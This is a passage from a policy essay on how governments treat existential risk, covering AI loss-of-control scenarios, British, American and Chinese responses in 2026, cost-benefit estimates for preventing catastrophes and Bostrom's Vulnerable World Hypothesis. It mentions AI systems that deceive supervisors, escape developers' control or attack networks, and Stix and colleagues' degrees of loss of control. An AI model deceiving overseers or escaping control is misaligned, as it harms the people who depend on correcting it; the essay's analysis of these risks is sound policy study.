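In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios involving loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without committing the government either way. He said that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that loss of control appeared in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

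Officials choose risks for the national assessment from such registers, so the answer shows that one department takes the scenarios seriously enough to record them. It does not show whether anyone has scored them against a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, a comparison that would help ministers divide money among these risks.

An Australian exercise shows what such a score might look like. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, published in 2025 by The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, reports that 64 experts in AI and governance applied the British method to AI in Australia. They put the chance that loss of control would cause serious harm within five years at 10–20%, which would score 4 out of 5 on the British scale, the same as a pandemic. They gave a 40–50% chance of serious harm from AI that makes dangerous abilities,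 such as building biological weapons, more widely available. Depending on the AI risk, 78–93% of the experts thought the government's measures were inadequate. According to the article, no agency was responsible for general-purpose AI.

These figures are expert judgements, and experts who agree to take part in such an exercise may be more worried than their colleagues. The figures also cover fairly small disasters, since "serious harm" here meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in damage. The Australian figure is roughly 20 to 40 times Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI, which is equivalent to about 0.5% over five years. Most of the difference probably reflects the size of the event. AI can thus pass every test in the British method even if the scenario on the matrix is one that a country would easily survive, much as flight disruption stands in for a great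 volcanic eruption.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to keep the small and large events apart. They place scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). This gives three degrees of loss of control:

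- *Deviation* causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that American officials use for a national-level event.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

The distinction matters because politicians use the term "loss of control" loosely. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the risk. The bill's definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which might describe a faulty customer-service program. Stix and colleagues warn that definitions this wide could produce false alarms and make people sceptical of the real danger. Their own scheme leaves out the lasting disempowerment of humanity because its nature is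 so uncertain, though Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe.

### Burnham's call for human control

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, went further than any of his predecessors on 30 November. Appearing before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He said the world was nearing a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

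- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham relied on a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. He read parts of it aloud in an exchange that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up their work. It was very uncertain, but thought AI's abilities might outpace people's ability to supervise it unless something changed. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that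 the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

This is the clearest case of a British government treating loss of control as an urgent matter of policy, though much of the announcement concerned cyber security. Burnham linked his warning to a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigations were still under way, but he thought the attack's speed and character pointed to the use of AI tools. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The most concrete measures were a national cyber security plan, due on 9 December, and a bill, with no date, that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget had added £500 million for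 testing advanced AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not give a breakdown of the sum.

Britain therefore responded to the risk of misuse with a bill and a national plan, and to the risk of loss of control with principles for other countries to discuss. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, so someone senior is at least responsible for the subject. But Britain had no legislation specific to AI when the year began, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated bill.

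### American leadership as the aim

American policy on loss of control has been less steady. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests on their most powerful models, which it defined as including systems that might use deception to escape human control. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

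On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The administration wanted to promote the technology, but gave it a name that Bostrom had used as the title of a book warning about its dangers.

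Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists its members as Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. They are to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Days earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

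The choice of an intelligence chief shows that the White House regards AI as a security matter, but the task force's stated purpose is competition. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers it would have. Its duties are also broader than the narrow mandate Rovner argues for. He would want intelligence agencies to learn what foreign laboratories are hiding, but Clayton's group is also supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations, for which an intelligence director has no special advantage.

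### What Trump and Xi agreed

During a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists this agreement as one of the eight. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though Xinhua's English list uses "AI".

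They met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi asked the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

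Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the most specific claim about the agreement, speaking to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would prevent a drone from choosing even a single target by itself, while the last would allow it to do so as long as a person had ordered the operation. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work.

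| Point of agreement | Evidence for it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written, in China's published list; the US announced it too |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written, in China's published list; the US announced it too |
| Agreement between the two militaries on crisis communication | Written, but only as something to conclude soon |
| The term "super intelligence" | White House account only |
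| Need for joint guardrails | Trump's spoken remarks |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

An earlier understanding was better documented. In November 2024, the US and Chinese governments both recorded in their written accounts that Biden and Xi wanted humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this principle to conventional war, but its only source is one official.

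Even a signed treaty on military decisions would leave most of the existential risk in place. A commander could approve every strike in a war while a company lost control of a model it was training. Burnham's principles deal with that loss of control, which the reported military agreement does not cover. The incident channel might cover it, depending on what the governments count as an incident. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link. It gave leaders a way to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, though it removed no warheads. An AI channel could be useful in the same limited way, for example if a system that had escaped from an American company were attacking Chinese networks and Beijing suspected Washington.

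### Sears's third case

Sears did not finish his case study of AI. Both of the narratives he described, one about the security of humanity and the other about national security, have been common since 2023, and the same government has often used both.

Burnham's appeal is the clearest example of the humanity narrative, because he asked all countries to accept the same limit. McCallum's speech belongs partly to the national narrative, because he described the task as "defending the realm". The American task force fits the national narrative by its own terms. Bessent combined the two narratives on television, saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" but also that a continued American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

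Sears's variables explain much of this. The distribution of power is unstable, as it was in 1946, because China is trying to close the gap. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, yet he insisted on keeping the lead, which implies that it could be lost. Domestic actors exert conflicting pressures. Company leaders warn about their own technology while racing to improve it, and British ministers hear from a testing institute that has no financial stake in the result. As for beliefs, Trump called the fears a hoax in September and discussed guardrails with Xi in November, but he did not accept international rules. A leader's belief that some danger exists may therefore matter less than what he thinks would be lost through restraint.

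When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, it led in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suspected a trick. In 2026 the call for safeguards comes from China, which is behind in AI, and the United States resists it. Xi may sincerely fear loss of control, but rules that slowed the leading American companies would also suit China, and his public statements cannot show which motive is stronger. An American official could distrust Xi's statements for the same reason that Soviet officials distrusted Baruch.

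On Sears's theory, the humanity narrative is not yet dominant, because the great powers have not agreed on anything that would limit either of them. The written agreements require them to give up almost nothing. The reported agreement on military decisions might also require little, since generals already want to keep command of their forces. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target. These agreements resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and which the superpowers signed expecting to give up little.

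### Why AI was different

Security institutions may have paid attention to AI because there was an identifiable rival, company leaders gave warnings, the risks were predicted to arrive soon, and incidents were visible. These factors did not all produce the same kind of attention.

Rivalry with China explains why the United States competes over AI. American officials were restricting chip exports to China before ChatGPT existed and before the AI companies' public warnings of 2023. The argument that rivalry between great powers can draw attention away from a global danger therefore needs some adjustment. In this case, rivalry made the technology behind the danger a national priority, but it displaced the willingness to accept limits on that technology.

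Rivalry cannot explain why MI5 and Burnham began to think about machines that escape control. Warnings from the industry seem to have mattered most here, and officials can set aside a philosopher's estimate more easily than a manufacturer's statement that its product may be dangerous. The British government acknowledged existential risk in 2023 after a meeting with company leaders. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he appeared in Parliament, and told MPs that people in the industry had themselves said that "intervention is needed".

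Such warnings call for caution because a company that describes its product as powerful enough to threaten humanity is also advertising it, and strict rules can hurt small competitors more than large firms. The AI Security Institute gives ministers a partly independent check, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. During the hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

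Near dates helped because they put the danger within the periods officials already plan for. Burnham said that self-improving AI had come much closer "in recent months". A department that plans two or five years ahead can act on that, but it would struggle with a risk spread evenly over a century. The institute's tests also made the demand for evidence easier to meet, because researchers can test in a controlled setting whether a model deceives its supervisors.

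The visible incidents had a narrower effect, because those Burnham cited were cyber attacks by people using AI and so supported spending on cyber security. They gave him a reason to talk about AI on a day when MPs were already asking about a stricken government department, and he also used the occasion to raise loss of control.

The research field also contributed, because its people were useful when governments suddenly wanted advice. The field had studied AI for longer and with more money than almost any other danger, and the Washington think tanks its donors supported already discussed policy in terms of strategic competition.

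### The comparison with engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics are the best comparison, because Ord ranks them second only to AI and they should be easier for a security institution to understand. They can involve an adversary, and states and terrorists have both sought biological weapons. Covid-19, which the Trump administration attributes to a laboratory leak, killed at least seven million people, a far worse precedent than anything AI has yet caused.

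Governments have taken some action against engineered pandemics. Britain published a Biological Security Strategy in 2023, and in May 2025 Trump restricted federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. But AI has had far more summits, task forces and leaders' meetings since 2023. Visible harm cannot be the main reason AI got more attention, because biology had caused much more of it.

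A country that leads in AI expects richer companies and stronger armed forces, while a country with the deadliest virus gains a weapon that might kill its own people. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly for this reason. Biological risk therefore lacks a similar race to keep it in front of presidents. The makers of biological tools also seldom tell prime ministers that their products might end humanity, and no one forecasts the year in which a biological catastrophe will become possible. Biological risks are also harder to test, because creating a pandemic virus to see whether it would spread creates the danger itself, whereas a laboratory can examine a dangerous AI model on an isolated computer.

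Concern about AI has indirectly brought some attention to engineered pandemics. The Australian experts' highest priority was the risk of AI helping people obtain dangerous capabilities, including biological weapons, and security bodies now test AI models for this ability. These tests cover only one route to an engineered pandemic, because they would not detect a skilled biologist who needs no help from AI.

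Yet international law offers more protection against biological risks than against AI, even though AI gets more attention from presidents and prime ministers. More than 180 countries have joined a weakly enforced treaty that bans biological weapons, and the most dangerous laboratories work under safety rules that predate the present concern by decades. Nothing comparable restrains the development of AI.

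### Protection or a race

The attention has produced some protection. Britain has a public institute that tests advanced models and studies how to control them, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The government also commissioned RAND to study how to detect and contain loss-of-control incidents. The United States and China have agreed to talk about accidents. These measures all date from 2023 or later, and all could help against the existential part of the risk.

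Much of this depends on the companies' goodwill, though. The American accord is voluntary. Burnham only asked developers to be transparent, and offered to help them with independent evaluation. None of these British, American or joint measures is known to let a government stop a company from training a system that the company cannot show to be safe.

Security institutions gave the subject prominence, but a state legislature and the EU's civil regulators did more to turn it into obligations. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify and report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk to assess and reduce.

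Competition may be increasing the danger. Stix and colleagues argue that economic and strategic pressure will lead organisations to use AI in more important settings, including defence, and to give it more freedom to act. They call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability to cause a catastrophe if something goes wrong. They think society will probably reach that state unless governments manage the pressure, but their argument is theoretical and they give no probabilities. They advise giving each system only the permissions its task requires. An army that fears losing to a faster opponent has a strong reason to give its systems more than that, which could lead to passive loss of control without any machine intending it.

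So far the race has affected policy more than the fear of extinction. Governments have spent money on capability and cyber defence, controlled the sale of chips and compared themselves with each other, but most proposals aimed at loss of control have not been put into practice. The Manchester Compact will be an early test of whether that can change. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham will need the agreement of both Xi, who has endorsed human control in general terms, and Trump, who told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules.

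## The case for closing the gap and the objections to it

The argument that security institutions should do more about existential risk rests on four premises:

- A nation does not survive the end of humanity.
- Some reductions in the risk are worth their cost to one nation's living citizens.
- Security institutions have money, intelligence and planning skills that other bodies lack.
- Some of these institutions create the risks.

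The premise about survival is true by definition if humanity becomes extinct, but it does not hold for everything Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe. A permanent world regime, for example, might suit the country that ran it, and that country's defence planners might call it a victory. A case aimed at defence ministries is therefore stronger when it concentrates on extinction and disasters that would kill much of the population.

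The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on its armed forces and has bunkers, emergency communication networks and plans for keeping a government running after a disaster. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the army, and Mike Rogers, a former chair of the House intelligence committee, wrote *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* in support of the bill that led to RAND's assessment. They called planning to keep a government running the "last line of defense" and argued that nobody can defend a country against threats they do not understand. They complained that the health department, NASA, the State Department and the Pentagon each handled one part of the problem, with different priorities and resources. They proposed a joint assessment, which is a much smaller step than putting the Pentagon in charge. Rovner's case for a narrow mandate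 also implies a limit on what intelligence agencies could usefully add.

Defence institutions create some of the risks themselves. Armed forces own the world's nuclear weapons, the Soviet state ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and defence ministries are now adopting AI. A health ministry cannot take missiles off alert, so defence institutions have to be involved to some extent in reducing these risks. Their involvement calls for caution, however, because officials who depend on a weapon have a motive to play down its dangers.

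### What a lower risk is worth to Americans

The premise about cost can be tested with numbers. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies have had to apply to major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley wanted a test that gives no weight to future generations. They think that if the loss of all future lives outweighs everything else, as the usual longtermist argument holds, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would soon remove it.

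The method puts a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million for a measure that saves one life on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and estimate it from surveys and the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, so $10 million is a cautious figure.

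With a population of 340 million and a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points (0.001), the simplest calculation is:

340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

This assumes a catastrophe that kills every American. Shulman and Thornley used a less extreme event that kills at least 5 billion of a world population below 9 billion. If everyone is equally exposed, an American's chance of dying is at least five in nine. They also chose the lowest official value of a life at the time and the highest official discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits.

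| | Simple version | Shulman and Thornley's cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 340 million | 330 million |
| An American's chance of dying in the catastrophe | 1 | 5/9 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $7 million |
| Cut in risk over ten years | 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 340,000 | 181,500 |
| Value before discounting | $3.4 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
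| Value discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $1.73 trillion | $646 billion |

They compare this with a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion. It would fund prototype vaccines against the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, a network that tests wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, research on AI safety, and steps to reduce nuclear danger such as taking land-based missiles off high alert. Even in the cautious version, the benefits are well above the cost. About 80% of them, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025, so a person who cares only about living citizens still has a reason to pay for it.

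### How far the result depends on the assumed reduction

The figure of 0.1 percentage points carries most of the weight. The table shows what other figures would give, with the cautious version discounted.

| Cut in risk over ten years | Simple version | Cautious version | Worth $400 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $17 trillion | $3.2 trillion | Yes |
| 0.1 | $3.4 trillion | $646 billion | Yes |
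| 0.01 | $340 billion | $65 billion | No |
| 0.001 | $34 billion | $6.5 billion | No |

The programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.012 percentage points in the simple version and 0.062 in the cautious one.

Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. But the thought experiment only makes the estimate easier to picture, without adding evidence for it.

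Comparing the required reduction with the total risk is more informative. Combining Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war gives a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. In the cautious version, the programme would have to remove roughly a thirtieth of the ten-year risk to break even, which seems a modest goal for $400 billion. If the true risk were a tenth as large, it would have to remove a third, so someone who doubts Ord's numbers can reasonably doubt the result.

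The programme as a whole could also pass the test even if some of its parts fail. About 94% of its listed costs are for biological measures and about 3% are for AI, which accounts for more than half of the total estimated risk. The biological measures have separate support. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If such pandemics happen about once a century, lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the measures would cost. This is the strongest part of the case because it relies on a kind of disaster that has already happened. The $10 billion for AI would need to cut the risk by only 0.0015 percentage points to pass the test, but there is no past disaster from which to judge whether research can achieve that.

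Adding up the claimed effects of separate measures would exaggerate the total. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research halves one of these chances and early detection halves the other. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but together they remove only three-quarters of a point.

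The calculation also does not show that defence ministries should do the work, since health and science agencies would spend nearly all the money. The nuclear measures are cheap, but they require armed forces to give up options they value, and a bigger budget does not make that easier.

An agency makes a political choice when it decides what to count as a benefit. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a dollar value on better health when it sets pollution limits, as it had long done. An administration that no longer assigns a value to preventing deaths from air pollution is unlikely to accept a multi-trillion-dollar figure for deaths in a catastrophe that has never happened.

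### Why governments may still spend too little

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, described human survival as a global public good in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). If one country makes a catastrophe less likely, every country benefits, including those that contributed nothing.

The incentive to wait for others is strongest in small countries. At $10 million a life, a country of 5 million people would gain $50 billion from a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. It would not pay $400 billion for that, and it would get the same protection free if the United States paid. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so only a small share of the lives saved would be American. But the benefits to Americans alone exceed the programme's cost, so free-riding does not justify American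 inaction on measures as cheap as these. Free-riding matters more for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure with the same effect, which would cost the United States more than the cautious estimate of the benefit to Americans but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

An arms race is a harder problem than free-riding. A country that pays for vaccines makes itself safer even if others do not pay. But if it slows its AI companies while a rival does not, it may fall behind, so it has a reason to refuse even if slowing them costs no money.

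Voters are another difficulty, because they can see a government respond to a disaster but not a disaster that it prevented. Leigh adds that a single voter gains almost nothing from studying such risks, because one vote has so little influence on them. Politicians who spend money on prevention must give up something visible for a success they cannot prove.

People's opinions on extinction do seem open to change, however. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Opinions that change this much might not last if taxes actually rose. But even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges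 that do little for most people now alive but where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Leigh also thinks economies favour dangerous inventions over protective ones. In his model, the probability of extinction, δ, depends on the stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and the stock of defences, *D*:

δ = δ(*A*, *D*), where ∂δ/∂*A* > 0 and ∂δ/∂*D* < 0

Whoever builds *A* gains profit or military advantage. Much of the benefit from *D* goes to competitors and to people not yet born, so companies and states build too little of it. Defence ministries buy both, so a larger defence budget might raise or lower the risk, depending on what they buy with it.

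The stakes are large even if future generations are not counted. The Australian Treasury lecture describes the economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk. Some versions that exclude people not yet born justify spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, or about $300 billion for the United States. The baseline version, which also excludes them, justifies more than 8%. The difference shows how sensitive such models are to their assumptions.

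### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

If even a selfish calculation can justify very large efforts, it matters what kind of effort governments make. Hobson and Corry point to a proposal in Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, as the most dramatic sign of where an uncritical embrace of security might lead. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

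His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not ban the materials or keep the method secret for long. He thinks deterrence would also fail, because more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people.

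The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and almost universally condemned.
- The world has no reliable way of solving its most serious coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake.
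- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Both thresholds are well short of extinction, so the argument does not depend on the value of future generations.

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around their neck fitted with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police.

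He does not say that governments should build this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, acknowledges that surveillance could entrench tyranny, and gives no overall verdict. He does claim that the hypothesis adds a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, in proportion to the chance that it is true. Hobson and Corry's objections bear on how much that reason can justify.

### Who counts as humanity

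Hobson and Corry object that the word "humanity" presents everyone as equally exposed to danger and equally responsible for it. The word has also not always included everyone. Europeans once classed some peoples as "savages", closer to nature than to humanity, and used violence against them in the name of civilisation. Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach to existential risk suits elites who are increasing the danger.

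Bostrom's paper gives a good example of unequal exposure when it says that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, although these did not destroy the societies that invented them. But his remedies do little about unequal power. He likens a state that refuses the necessary surveillance, even because its citizens value privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. In practice the most powerful governments would probably decide which states had failed.

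One reply is that a focus on national security hides more than a focus on "humanity" does. Britain's risk assessment leaves out nearly all the deaths in a foreign nuclear war, and Shulman and Thornley likewise assign no value to foreigners' lives in the main result of their calculation. A policy that counts everyone at least includes those losses, and it can still record who faces the most danger.

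Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, which they submitted as evidence to the Cabinet Office. They argued that injustice contributes to global risks by leaving societies vulnerable and making cooperation harder. They recommended citizens' assemblies to inform decisions about which risks to reduce, and a commissioner to represent future generations. Hobson was one of the eight authors, so he evidently does not think the problem rules out work on existential risk. These proposals would give British citizens a larger voice, but would still give none to people in other countries who bear the consequences of British decisions.

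### Emergency powers without an end

An emergency can end if the threat behind it passes, but a risk in Corry's sense may never go away. The conditions for an engineered pandemic, for example, will last as long as people study biology. Hobson and Corry fear that governments which treat risks as threats will acquire emergency powers that never lapse.

Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so a surveillance system would have to be in place beforehand. Governments could build one and leave it mostly unused, but he acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself create a danger. He also predicts that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

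Cost-benefit analysis offers limited protection against intrusive security measures. Bostrom considers constant monitoring at a price of $140 per person a year, which for 340 million Americans comes to $476 billion over a decade. If the monitoring cut the risk of an event that kills 15% of them by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 51,000 lives in expectation, worth $510 billion at $10 million each. An official who counted only deaths and dollars would approve it. To reject it on these numbers, the official would also have to put a value on privacy and on the danger of tyranny.

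The best reply is that most useful measures need no exceptional powers. *Symposium introduction*, which opens a debate about a book on "just securitisation", links the moral problem to measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily consider unacceptable. Testing wastewater and stockpiling vaccines are not such measures. Bostrom himself suggests starting with limited steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

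Exceptional measures may still be justified in some cases, and the book's theory sets out when they are morally permissible. A legislature could apply that idea by making each exceptional power expire unless members vote to renew it. Bostrom proposes a technical safeguard, "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before a surveillance system operates, and officials see only the information they legitimately need.

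In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's former co-editor, proposed two less intrusive measures. The first is to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify dangerous lines of research before anyone pursues them. The second is to reduce totalitarianism, which he thinks drives some people to want civilisation destroyed. The title refers to a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If Ćirković is right, mass surveillance could drive some people to attempt the kind of attack it is meant to prevent.

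Both proposals have problems. A map of the most dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to build them, and a character in a novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from a weapon that is very easy to make by only 5% or 10%, because a few such people would be enough. Still, neither proposal would require governments to watch everybody.

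Treating a danger as a security issue does not automatically lead to emergency rule. *Emergency measures?* (McDonald, 2024) contrasts terrorism with climate change. Western states have treated both as security issues, and both involve uncertainty, but terrorism was far more prominent on the security agenda early this century, even though climate change is the more fundamental threat to life. Governments are therefore probably most likely to abuse emergency powers where they can imagine a human enemy, as with engineered pandemics and the misuse of AI.

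These replies work for limited measures that a parliament can review, but not for the general system that Bostrom describes. That system has to stay ready for a discovery that might come at any time, so a parliament could never safely let it lapse.

### Methods built for rivalry

Hobson and Corry's remaining objection is that the word "security" brings with it a habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". Its modern political meaning developed from about 1940, as governments replaced ministries of war with national security institutions. If governments brought the same habit to protecting the planet, a global security elite might extend its existing power while claiming to protect everyone.

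Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good because nobody could try an alternative.

Surveillance would do little about conflict between states. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and watching citizens more closely would not remove a government's temptation to use it. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars relied on states strong enough to tax, conscript and persuade their populations, so better tools of social control might make such wars worse.

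However, security practice also includes cooperation between enemies, who have agreed to inspections, hotlines and limits on weapons. Sears based his idea of mutual restraint on that kind of arrangement. Bostrom's argument supports institutions that can settle the few disputes that would otherwise devastate civilisation. It does not require a world government with general powers, and states could keep control of everything else.

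This objection is nevertheless the hardest to answer in practice. Hobson and Corry ask whether national security is obsolete for existential risks or people only wish it were. Governments' response to AI suggests it is not obsolete, since the United States and China have both acknowledged a shared danger but continue to compete.

### Three designs

Reformers can give work on existential risk to defence institutions, a civilian office or an international body, each of which deals with a different part of the problem.

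| Design | Main strength | Which of Hobson and Corry's objections it meets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider defence mandate | Money, planning skill and control of the weapons | None | Encourages secrecy and rivalry |
| Civilian risk office with security input | Public scrutiny and a view across departments | Permanent emergency powers; part of the objection about unequal exposure | Little power over armed forces |
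| International bodies | Shared costs and inspection of all members | Methods built for rivalry; part of the objection about unequal exposure | Depend on powerful states |

Widening the defence mandate would bring in the institution with the most money. It would also make soldiers responsible for dangers they can prevent by changing their own plans, such as an accidental nuclear launch. But it would put risks into the part of government most used to secrecy and to thinking about enemies. For pandemics, it could also draw money and authority away from health agencies that already know the subject. The strongest argument for a wider mandate is that it might make defence officials accountable for the risks they create, but a government can do that without also making them responsible for risks they don't create.

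A civilian risk office would assess dangers across government and receive intelligence from the security services. It could not command police or troops or declare an emergency, and it could publish most of its work. The Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* lists several proposals for such a body. One for New Zealand is a parliamentary commissioner with teams from different disciplines. A British proposal combines an Office of Risk Management with a National Extreme Risks Institute, much like the chief risk officer and institute that *Future Proof* recommended. The American proposal is a taskforce drawn from several agencies.

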